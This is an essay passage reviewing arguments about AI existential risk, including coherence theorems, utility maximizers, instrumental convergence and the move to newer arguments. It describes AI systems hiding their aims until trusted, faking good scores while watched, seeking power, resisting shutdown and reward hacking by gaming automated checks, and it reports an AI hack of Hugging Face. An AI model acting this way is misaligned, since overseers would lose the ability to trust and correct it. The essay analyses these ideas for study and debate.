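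Hindsight is a problem for people who defend old warnings. In the ozone case, it seems obvious now that "chlorine destroys ozone" was the important part and the exact cycle of reactions was not. But we know about the hole over Antarctica, and someone in 1984 might have picked out the wrong part.

Stanford's objection has less force against the three checks, because they test an argument rather than a claim about nature. You can find out whether Fresnel's calculation uses the ether by trying to do it without the ether, and you would have gotten the same answer in 1818. The Dutch analysts could likewise trace the 2035 date without knowing what the glaciers would do. The objection has more force against assumptions nobody has noticed, because you can't delete a claim that no one has written down. The ozone modelers of the early 1980s were in roughly that position when their models included only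 reactions between gases.

### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence as a quantity

A dispute from the autumn of 2026 is a good test of the checks because nobody knows yet how it will turn out. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the writer Scott Alexander had been arguing about AI for years. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) introduced email exchanges from that year, in which both took part, on whether ever larger language models would eventually do all the intellectual work people do. In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), where he set out his arguments and called most of the scenarios in which AI destroys humanity preposterous.

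Pinker objects that AI risk scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull people and smart people to AI, and ends in a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that its knowledge is limited by what anyone can learn from observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he needs no such theory. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass human beings. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to think it will do so just before it reaches us. (He also lists earlier forecasts in which Pinker underrated the models, a matter that concerns Pinker's reliability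 more than this argument.)

A good part of Alexander's argument survives without the idea of a single scale. One decathlete can beat another in all ten events without anyone deciding how to add a long jump to a javelin throw. Likewise, we can call a newer model more capable if it is at least as good as an older one at nearly everything. The claim that "at some point this intelligence will exceed human intelligence" is harder to keep, because it describes a single moment only if there is a single scale. If two athletes win five events each, which one is better depends on the scoring. Similarly, a model might be far ahead of people in mathematics and well behind them in something else for a long time.

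One can repair the argument by listing the abilities that the feared harm requires and assessing each one separately. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes at length an ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, an AI system hides its aims until people trust it, fills the prairies with factories, and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. That takes skill at deception, engineering and biology, plus enough planning to combine them. It doesn't take omniscience or unrelated skills such as writing poetry. After this repair, Pinker's objection no longer defeats the scenario, but the scenario's defenders have more to show, because they can no longer assume that progress in one ability means progress in the others.

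Alexander thinks that treating intelligence as one number is, in Musgrave's terms, a negligible falsehood, and he offers evidence for this. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, a pattern psychologists summarize with a common factor called *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats and other animals. He adds that the AI models that translate best also write the best poems and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

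His evidence from AI is weaker than his evidence from people. Newer models are better at most things, so most skills will look connected if you compare models from different years. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies also rise together, because both rise with age. A better test would compare models of about the same date and cost, or check whether skills developers ignored improved as fast as the ones they worked on. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, goes further and argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence, whatever it turns out to be, comes in amounts.

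Alexander's short reply doesn't answer the other half of Pinker's objection, that even a system better than people at every mental task would have to wait for some experiments to finish. How much this matters depends on the warning. Long waits would rule out a scenario in which AI remakes the world in a few months, but they could still leave time for people to gradually lose control over twenty years.

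The remaining question is whether the dispute changes any decision. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a mock judgment in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) has her observe that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose banning it. If so, settling what intelligence is would not change their main recommendations. It could still affect how strict the rules should be and how soon they should start. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, and someone who believed that would make much greater sacrifices to avoid it than someone who thought the scenarios preposterous.

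### Direction, speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams thinks many disputes about AI follow this pattern. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes three beliefs common among people who work on AI risk: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each belief combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the skeptics but thinks their strongest arguments dispute only the speed and scale. At most, these arguments show that AI will improve itself more slowly than the believers expect, that its abilities will be more uneven, and that the economy will take longer to change.

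Pinker's point about experiments fits this description well, since waiting slows progress without reversing it. The point about a single quantity fits less well, because if abilities can vary independently, there may be several directions to be right or wrong about.

Being right about the direction of an effect can be worth very little. The 1986 critics of nuclear winter agreed that smoke would cool the land, but Sagan's policy depended on how much. A skeptic who expects superintelligence in forty years and a believer who expects it in three agree on the direction, but they would want very different things from a government this year. Williams also says that skeptics have tended to underestimate the speed of progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did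 so in July 2025.

None of the three beliefs implies that AI will harm anyone. Someone could accept all of them, including the full speed and scale, and expect a wonderful result. So skeptics who concede the direction are conceding that AI will become much more powerful, and a critic who warns of disaster still has to argue that this kind of power leads to harm. For a long time, the usual argument was that a sufficiently capable machine would act like an expected utility maximizer.

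## Early AI risk arguments and the explicit utility maximizer

The best-known early argument for AI risk draws on work by Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It has three premises:

1. The maximizer premise: a highly capable AI system will act like an expected utility maximizer, because an agent that chooses in any other way wastes what it has.
2. The mismatch premise: the system's goals will probably differ from ours, because a machine can be very intelligent and have almost any goal.
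3. The power premise: power and resources help with almost any goal, so the system will try to get them and will resist being switched off.

The argument needs both premises. A maximizer with exactly our goals could gather power without harming us, and a system that pursued strange goals only now and then might be only a nuisance.

### Whether the function had to be explicit

The coherence argument concerns how an agent chooses, whatever is inside it, so the maximizer premise does not need an explicitly written utility function. People who dismiss the risk argument often point out, correctly, that nobody writes a utility function into a neural network, but removing the written function from the premise changes nothing that depends on it.

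The written function matters more to the mismatch premise, because many early examples involve a machine that follows an instruction literally. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) quotes one from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone asks a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone alive tumors so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad, a philosopher, agrees that such disasters would be easy to cause if people had to turn their values into a formula, but he doubts that they would have to with a system that understands ordinary language. He gave the cancer task to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked whether it would infect people to speed up the research. It refused and gave the moral reasons.

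This removes a popular reason for expecting a mismatch. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence about what it will do in the middle of a task, and a model that hacks a website during a test may be able to explain why hacking is wrong. Training can also produce the wrong goal without anyone writing a formula for human values. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to put a bucket over its head because developers rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks that such failures become rarer as training covers more situations, and that none so far has produced anything close to a goal that would lead a system to disempower humanity.

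### The axioms and the money pump

The maximizer premise gets its authority from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. They considered an agent that compares gambles, where a certain outcome counts as a gamble with only one possible result, and they stated four conditions on its preferences:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
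- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** mixing the same alternative into two options doesn't reverse a preference. If you prefer tea to coffee, you also prefer a coin flip between tea and juice to a coin flip between coffee and juice.
- **Continuity:** if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer some gamble with a high enough chance of A, and otherwise C, to having B for certain. You also prefer B to some gamble with a high enough chance of C, and otherwise A.

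An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

The idea of losing money or being outcompeted is not in the theorem. The coherence argument adds it with examples called money pumps. Suppose a travel-booking agent prefers an aisle seat to a window seat, a window seat to an exit row, and an exit row to an aisle seat, and will pay $5 for each improvement. Starting with a window seat, it pays $5 to move to the aisle, $5 to move to the exit row, and $5 to move back to the window. It is now $15 poorer in the same seat, and after a hundred rounds it will have lost $1,500.

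A capable agent would presumably notice this and stop, which seems to require giving up the circular preferences. If there were a similar trap for every violation of the axioms, and capable agents avoided them all, they would choose like expected utility maximizers.

### Shah's objection

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepts, for the sake of argument, that a very capable agent will look to us like an expected utility maximizer. Shah points out that this lets us predict almost nothing about what the agent will do, because any behavior maximizes some utility function.

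Consider a robot that lies on the floor and twitches at random. Let a utility function give one point whenever the robot does exactly what it in fact does in that situation, and no points when it does anything else. The robot earns a point at every moment, and no other way of behaving would earn more. So it is a perfect maximizer, and it is harmless. (Someone who had used the same construction in a paper later added that the points have to stop for good after any departure. Otherwise the robot might gain by getting up once to protect itself and collecting more points later.)

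In a later comment, Shah gave another reason to doubt that the theorem could support a fear of AI. In a world without chance, where an AI can predict the result of every action exactly, it never faces a gamble, so most of the axioms no longer matter. About all that remains is the requirement that its preferences not be circular. If a superintelligent machine is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous in that one too, but nobody could derive a catastrophe from that requirement alone.

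In Pollock's terms this is an undercutting defeater, and Shah has been careful not to claim more than that. In the original post he argued against the claim that any intelligent agent must be goal-directed, meaning that it reliably steers towards certain outcomes, but not against the separate claim that people are likely to build goal-directed agents. About a year later he wrote that he did not think the arguments for AI risk were wrong, only that they rested on intuitions rather than provable theorems. He thought people probably would build goal-directed agents, and this worried him. He had also become more open to the idea that reinforcement learning would lead to very powerful AI, which made goal-directed systems seem more likely to him than before.

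### Replies to Shah

Some readers think Shah corrected a claim that Yudkowsky never made. They take him to mean that if an agent is already goal-directed, expected utility is the right way to describe how it pursues its goals. Shah replied that this hardly matters, since many people had come to believe that the theorem itself showed that advanced AI would be goal-directed. If these readers are right about Yudkowsky, the theorem was never meant to establish the maximizer premise, and the argument needs another reason to expect goal-directed machines.

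In a 2026 comment on Shah's post, Yudkowsky argued that reinforcement learning grades later outcomes, so it penalizes an agent that runs around in circles. He thinks it would also remove strange preferences about whole histories, such as a preference for having made a particular series of twitches. His example was the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which he said succeeded because training had made the models coherent enough to carry it out. Salvaggio's *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (2026) traces the current alarm about extinction to July press reports that a "rogue" OpenAI model had hacked the site, and objects to the habit of reading intentions into such behavior.

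This is a better argument than the theorem, but it depends on how companies train AI, not on what any intelligent agent must be like. Another commenter illustrated the difference with a class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market. They don't care about winning and only want the prices to show funny numbers, so nobody takes the easy profits. Someone replied that such players would soon run out of pretend money, and that players who wanted profits would then set the prices. Both commenters are right about the class, because competition rewards players who care about the outcome, but only if the class contains some.

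Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument "technically sound" and tries to repair the link between coherence and goal-directed behavior. You could describe the twitching robot as a maximizer, but you would learn nothing, because you would already need to know every twitch to write down its utility function. The description is useful for a chess program, because "it wants to win" predicts moves you haven't seen. Fernandez suggests that if it is useful to model something as a maximizer, its behavior will seem goal-directed. This definition is sensible, but it leaves open how many AI systems will fit it.

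Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, when what matters is what is likely. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits a system's behavior, but the system may still be in conflict with itself. She compares two couples in parked cars, one enjoying the car and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but you would expect only the first to stay parked.

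Grace applies this to a shopping assistant that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting you to evenings. You now pay $6 for a membership with morning classes that you can't attend. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence, but more likely it wants you to have a good membership and to keep your money, and weighs the two differently from one step to the next. In that case it has a reason to change itself, and its makers have a reason to change it if they notice the waste. It may also lose out to a more consistent rival.

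Grace thinks a system that changes for this reason will usually keep roughly the goals it had and pursue them with less waste. She doubts that an assistant that cares inconsistently about money would end up caring about a precise series of twitches. So becoming more coherent should usually make a system more goal-directed and at least slightly more dangerous.

But she doesn't know how strong this pressure is. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, yet in well-known experiments they still choose between gambles in ways that no utility function fits. A system without anything like preferences might not be under this pressure at all, although its makers could still push it in the same direction. Her reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it weakens the claim from "capable agents will be maximizers" to "capable agents will tend to move that way", which supports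 much less confidence in the conclusion.

### Thornley's objection and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step. People who use the coherence argument often cite theorems as proof that any agent that doesn't act like an expected utility maximizer risks choosing something worse, by its own standards, than another option it had. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about avoidable losses. The theorems that are about them either concern only an agent's beliefs or assume that its preferences are complete.

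An agent that always has to act can still violate completeness, because it can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Suppose you can't choose between job offers in Lisbon and Oslo. If you were indifferent, as you are between two identical $10 bills, an extra $10 a year from either employer would settle the matter. It probably wouldn't, in which case you have a preferential gap, a lack of preference that small improvements don't remove. An agent with such gaps violates completeness, and no utility function can represent its preferences. A utility function assigns each option a number, so either one option has a higher number and is preferred, or the numbers are equal and any improvement breaks the tie.

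Such an agent is vulnerable to a money pump, but a weak one. Say you hold the Lisbon offer with the extra $10. Someone offers to swap it for Oslo, and you accept, since you don't prefer either. They then offer to swap Oslo for Lisbon without the extra $10, and you accept that too. You have given up $10 for nothing. Unlike the travel agent, you didn't have to accept either trade. Thornley proposes that you never choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, once you have given up Lisbon with the extra $10, you refuse Lisbon without it and keep Oslo. He shows that an agent can follow the rule without acting against any of its preferences, provided it has no circular preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can plan ahead.

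The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who has written a book defending money-pump arguments, replied that the rule makes no sense at the moment you apply it. By the time someone offers you Lisbon without the extra $10, the better Lisbon offer is gone, and you don't prefer Oslo to what is left, so your past choices give you no reason to refuse. This may be a good objection to calling the rule rational. Thornley answers that the maximizer premise is a prediction about what advanced AI will do, and an AI could easily follow the rule whether or not it is rational.

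Other defenders thought Thornley was being too literal, since many real theorems concern agents that choose consistently, and completeness seemed reasonable to them for any powerful and useful system. Some commenters answered that comparing every pair of options takes a lot of computation, and that an agent that fills gaps in its preferences by guessing may create circular preferences, which are worse. One defender made the more modest prediction that AI systems will be coherent enough that we can't rely on their incoherence to shut them down.

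That version is the one that matters for safety, and Thornley's objection has a practical consequence for it. He has since proposed deliberately training agents to have gaps in their preferences. An agent with no preference between being switched off sooner or later, even when one option comes with a small reward, would have little reason to use resources to prevent shutdown. This plan could not work if every capable agent had to become a maximizer. Correcting the error therefore removes a reason for fear and leaves open a way to reduce the danger.

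### Grace's pseudo-agents

In a later list of counterarguments to the case for AI risk, Grace raises a doubt that applies even if machines turn out to be goal-directed. People use "goal-directed" both for systems that take every opportunity to bring about an outcome and for systems that reliably push towards one but don't take every opportunity. Grace calls the second kind pseudo-agents. No physical system can compute the best action in every situation, so everything goal-directed is a pseudo-agent to some extent, including us.

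She describes a range that starts with a thermostat, which keeps your room at 68 degrees and does nothing else. A cleverer version might also open the windows. A machine far along the range renovates your house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees. Businesses have good reason to want something cleverer than a thermostat, but it doesn't follow that they want, or will get, a machine that extreme.

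The economic argument and the danger argument may rely on different meanings of the same word, much as Müller and Cannon thought "intelligence" changed its meaning between premises. Grace doesn't treat this as proof of safety, because she thinks people are probably not very far along the range toward maximizers but are already enough like them to be alarming.

### How far power helps with any goal

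In a 2012 paper, Bostrom claimed that certain means would help an agent reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. This idea is called instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of finding a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. Even without knowing its purpose, we could tell that advanced aliens had built it, because many different purposes would call for something like it.

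Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the idea in 2021, using a model in which an agent moves between states and some choices keep more states within reach. For example, a machine might be able to let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then pick any of three others. If the four outcomes are ranked at random, the best one is among those three in 18 of the 24 possible rankings, so a maximizer with a random goal will stay on 75% of the time. If staying on opened up 99 outcomes instead of three, it would stay on 99% of the time. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later found the same tendency in some agents that are not maximizers, such as ones that settle for any outcome that is good enough.

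The weak point is the random ranking, because developers do not draw goals at random and a trained system may strongly prefer being switched off when someone asks. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner rejects the idea that instrumental convergence is simply a fact about which plans work. Predicting that AI will cause harm also requires a view about how an AI system tends to select plans. Turner adds that this does not show that building such systems is safe.

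Thorstad separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will seek power, and that they will seek it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He doesn't dispute the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The warning depends on the third claim, and he thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it. For that claim to hold, a system's goals must be badly wrong in a particular way. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that wouldn't lead it to take over the world.

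Thorstad's comparison shows that someone can want power without seeking it by any means, but not that AI systems will have the scruples that keep most people from robbing banks. If AI systems lack those scruples, it is much easier to conclude that they will pursue power because it is useful to them. The power premise therefore depends partly on the mismatch premise.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also distinguishes between power being useful and an agent pursuing it, and *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* adopts this distinction. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow writes that Bostrom takes convergence as a reason to think that catastrophe is the default result of building superintelligence. Gallow tested this by giving an imaginary agent random desires and working out which choices it would tend to make. The agent tended to leave less to chance, keep its existing desires,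 and choose what left it more choices later. Gallow didn't find a general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's prediction weakly at best.

Philosophers disagree even about whether a rational agent must preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it need not. If you are saving for a boat and then stop wanting one, you have never failed to do what your goals at the time required, because you saved while you wanted the boat and now have no reason to. An obvious reply is that while you still wanted the boat, you had some reason to avoid anything likely to change your mind.

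*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that agents will seek power, but argues that the claim may not help much with predictions, because you often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power unless you know what it wants. The key to a laboratory, for example, is more useful to a chemist than the key to a vault, but a banker would prefer the vault key. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. The early warning was about agents in that position, so the objection counts more against using the claim to predict what today's models will do than against the scenario that Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared.

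In the LessWrong post *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) goes further and suspects that nobody can fix the concept. Arepo thinks it has been defined so vaguely that it may never have yielded a real prediction, and that on the best reading its predictions are poor. Arepo, who claims no expertise in the field, also complains that people on AI safety forums still rely on the concept, including to interpret the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint about vagueness is fair to looser uses of the idea, but less so to Turner's theorem and Gallow's calculation, which are precise enough that readers can see their exact assumptions.

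### Whether current models act like maximizers

The points above concern what a theorem or an argument would show. Two studies of existing models seem to reach opposite conclusions.

For *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models, 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary, and told each model to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate how likely each model was to choose one outcome over the other.

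They then fitted each outcome with an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², that measures how much its utility varies. The predicted probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the bell curve. If the parrot has an average of 1, the other outcome has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If no set of averages and variances fits the choices well, the preferences are incoherent.

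Larger models gave more decisive answers and had fewer circular preferences. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled groups of three outcomes formed a circle. A model that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a circle in a quarter of such groups, so this is strong evidence that the answers follow some ordering. Together with the results on gambles, it makes it hard to defend the claim that language models have nothing like a utility function.

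The evidence from Mazeika and colleagues falls well short of showing that the models are maximizers. A model that always chose the more cheerful sentence would also avoid circular preferences. Because the models had to answer "A" or "B", the questions could not directly reveal the preferential gaps that Thornley describes. They treated decisive answers as a sign of completeness, whereas a test for gaps would slightly improve one option and see whether the choice changed. A ranking of imagined outcomes also doesn't show that a model would try to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

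Hägele and colleagues looked at mistakes instead of stated preferences. In their terms, the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run is bias, and the part that changes is variance:

error = bias² + variance

They measured incoherence as variance divided by error, which ranges from 0, if the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, if its mistakes have no consistent direction. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

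Incoherence grew with longer reasoning, but harder questions also take longer. Among runs on the same question, the longer ones were still more incoherent, though about as accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked a question about being disconnected, which is not what you would expect from a system with a settled drive to stay on.

Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As the networks grew, variance came to account for most of the remaining error.

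Incoherence, measured as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise while models improve. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, half of it variance, and a larger model has an error of 0.10, of which 70% is variance. The larger model is more incoherent, yet its variance is 0.07 rather than 0.20 and its consistent error is 0.03 rather than 0.20. The lower consistent error would reassure someone worried about a model that steadily does the wrong thing, but the lower variance might alarm someone worried that a model could carry out a long plan without blundering.

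Most of the conflict between the studies comes from how they treat variation in a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers to find a stable average, while Hägele and colleagues measured how far individual answers stray from the average. A person can have settled tastes and still make careless mistakes, and the same could be true of a language model.

A takeover would require a long series of actions, so the mistakes matter, and the study by Hägele and colleagues is evidence against the early picture of a perfectly consistent machine. But they also found that averaging several answers, or giving a model a larger reasoning budget, reduced incoherence. Companies that sell AI agents have good reason to use such methods because they want the agents to finish long tasks reliably. Today's models are not the maximizers that the early writers described, but they do have some of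 the consistent preferences that such a machine would need.

### What the corrections leave standing

Shah and Thornley both undercut the maximizer premise. Shah argues that a system can maximize some utility function without steering towards outcomes in a way we should fear. Thornley argues that a machine need not become a maximizer to avoid wasting its resources. Neither gives a reason to think that future systems won't be goal-directed, and neither addresses the mismatch premise. Gallow and Thorstad mostly don't dispute the maximizer premise. They weaken the power premise, though they accept that power is useful for many goals.

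The theorem had seemed to give a reason to fear any sufficiently intelligent machine, however people built it. Without it, the maximizer premise becomes a forecast about particular training methods and what companies will want from their products. Training that rewards results supports the forecast, and the inconsistency of current models is some evidence against it. Losing the theorem removes most of the reason for confidence for people who relied on it, but very little for those who always relied on how people train AI.

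Suppose someone in the first group gave the maximizer premise a probability of 95%, the mismatch premise 50% if the maximizer premise is true, and the power premise 60% if both of the others are true. The mechanism's probability would then be 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 29%. If Shah and Thornley persuade them to lower the maximizer premise to 60%, the mechanism's probability falls to 18%. If Gallow and Thorstad then persuade them to halve the probability of the power premise, it falls to 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show how several good corrections can remove most of the support for a mechanism without making it negligible. They cover only this mechanism, so anyone who accepts a newer argument that doesn't rely on the maximizer would have to count that argument separately.

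## Whether later AI risk arguments are new evidence or a rescue

Many people still worry about AI but no longer rely on the utility maximizer. To a skeptic, they can look like the critic of the dam, who always had another reason. They usually say that they learned how companies build AI and found that the new systems were dangerous for other reasons.

### How the case changed after 2014

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the fullest version of the early case. In 2019 Tom Adamczewski, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, identified three features of it: Bostrom focused on the alignment problem (the difficulty of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend), assumed that one system would probably jump far ahead of the rest, and concluded that an existential catastrophe (extinction or something about as final) was likely.

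Several other steps in the argument depended on the sudden jump in abilities. Without it, no single system would be strong enough to overpower everyone else, and people could learn by trial and error which systems had bad goals. Bostrom also warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. If abilities grow gradually, weaker systems should try to deceive people first, and do it badly enough to be caught.

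Later writers dropped some of these features. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace kept the alignment problem without the jump, and argued that human values would slowly lose their influence as AI systems spread through the economy. Others also dropped the alignment problem and warned that people could misuse AI, that it could make war between great powers more likely, or that competition could erode things people value. Adamczewski thought these last harms were rarely existential in scale, so anyone who moved to one of them had weakened the conclusion as well as changed the argument.

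Adamczewski also found the newer arguments less detailed than Bostrom's, and often couldn't tell which argument motivated people. One reader replied that gradual progress might not solve the alignment problem. Even an obvious fault can be hard to fix, and a faulty system may be useful enough that people keep using it.

Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the institute, went through the early arguments in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He had found them convincing at first but had come to doubt several steps. One was the inference that an AI system would probably have a dangerous goal because most possible goals would be dangerous. If an airplane has ten windows that can each be open or shut, 1,023 of the 1,024 arrangements leave at least one open. Nobody expects to fly with an open window, though, because engineers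 don't choose arrangements at random.

Garfinkel found some of the newer arguments more plausible but said many of them consisted of a couple of blog posts from the previous year. He would not have felt comfortable urging people to spend millions of dollars or change careers on that basis alone. He still supported more work on AI safety because he thought the concerns were plausible and few people were working on them.

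### A dispute about whether anything had changed

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, listed the different arguments for working on AI safety and found their number suspicious. He wrote that keeping the same conclusion while your reasons for it change is a warning sign of motivated thinking.

A commenter who had taken part in the early discussions thought this was unfair to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, saying that many of the supposedly new arguments had been there from the start, with less emphasis. For example, early writers already worried that a world with many competing AI systems might end badly, which was one reason some of them hoped for a single system in control.

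Ngo apologized and said he had meant the field as a whole. He offered three explanations for the change. Newcomers might have joined because of the old arguments, rejected them and developed their own. The original writers might have changed their minds. Or readers might have misunderstood the original writers, so that only the emphasis had changed. He thought either of the first two would be weak evidence against the field's importance, and doubted that any one explanation accounted for most of the change.

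Another commenter thought the arguments had changed mostly in emphasis. Early writers assumed that nobody could build a dangerous AI directly, so they had to explain how a weaker one would improve itself. Once researchers began building impressive abilities one at a time, self-improvement mattered less to the argument.

The first commenter also objected that some arguments would change in any important field, so only an unusual number of changes should count against it. Ngo replied that he had found more changes than he had expected. His opinion of the original arguments had fallen from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good", and his confidence had fallen slightly with it. The commenter accepted this. Someone who had expected the changes had no reason to lower their confidence when they learned of them.

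### How the newer arguments work

The newer argument with the most evidence concerns training on measured success. Suppose developers train a model on programming tasks and reward it when its program passes a set of automatic checks. On a hard task, honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Occasionally the model tries a trick instead, such as writing a program that recognizes the checks and returns whatever they expect, and this passes 80% of the time. Training makes rewarded behavior more likely, so the trick becomes more common. If a task is impossible, honest attempts never pass, so training can reinforce only cheating.

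This is called reward hacking. It requires only a gap between what the developers measure and what they want, and a model able to find that gap. It doesn't depend on a utility function or a theorem about rational agents. Better checks close some gaps, but a more capable model can find others.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano explained how this could end in disaster without any sudden jump. Companies and governments would use AI to improve whatever they can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, which is easier to reduce than crime itself. Trial and error would also make the systems better at manipulating people, who would gradually lose control as human reasoning became unable to compete. Christiano acknowledged that people could reasonably disagree about whether the systems' purposes were much worse than those of corporate shareholders or corrupt officials. He also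 described a more abrupt danger, in which training happens to produce systems that seek influence. Such systems would have a reason to score well while developers were watching, so good scores would not reveal them.

Many steps separate a model that fakes its test results from one that helps take control away from humanity. People would have to hand over important work before fixing the cheating, and the cheating would have to become more ambitious as models improved. Much of the disagreement is about those two steps.

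Alexander Turner, who had argued that instrumental convergence depends on how an AI system selects plans, has described another way a system could come to seek power. Training reinforces whatever gets tasks done, and getting money, access or permissions helps with many tasks. A system could therefore learn to seek them out of habit, much as a lifelong saver may keep saving with nothing left to buy. This could happen even in a system that plans badly, because it would not have to reason that power serves its goals.

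Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein concede in an essay for AI Frontiers that language models are not maximizers. They are more concerned about conflict. They expect people and AI systems to have reasons both to cooperate and to fight, and think the outcome will depend on what each side expects the other to do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government and a group of AI systems can each hold back or attack. If both hold back, each gains 10. If only one attacks, it gains 5 and the other loses 20. If both attack, each loses 10. Let p be the probability one side assigns to the other attacking. For that side, holding back is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, and attacking is worth 5(1 − p) − 10p, or 5 − 15p. Holding back is better only if p is below one third. A side that thinks the other is 40% likely to attack therefore does better by attacking, even though both sides prefer peace to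 war.

If trade made peace worth 15 instead of 10, each side would hold back as long as p was below one half. Salib and Goldstein propose something similar, in which sufficiently capable AI systems would have the right to make contracts, own property and bring some kinds of lawsuit. A developer worried about reward hacking would look for better checks instead, so someone who replaces one argument with another may also have to change remedies.

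### Telling a discovery from a rescue

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that scientists routinely protect their central ideas from awkward results by changing other assumptions, and that this can be reasonable. He called a research program progressive if its changes predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the changes only accommodate known facts.

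Astronomy has an example of each kind of change. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that spot. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit either, Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, later called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades without confirming it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier was trying to save the same theory both times, so you can't tell from his motives which planet was real.

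For AI, this means looking for predictions that people made before the evidence came in. Reward hacking does well on this test. A decade ago, it already had a well-known example, an AI system in a boat-racing game that learned to circle and collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. If training on measured success is a real source of danger, models should keep finding unintended ways to score well, and more capable models should find more elaborate ones. In 2020, Garfinkel also predicted that with gradual progress, people would probably see minor versions of any serious safety problem before extreme ones.

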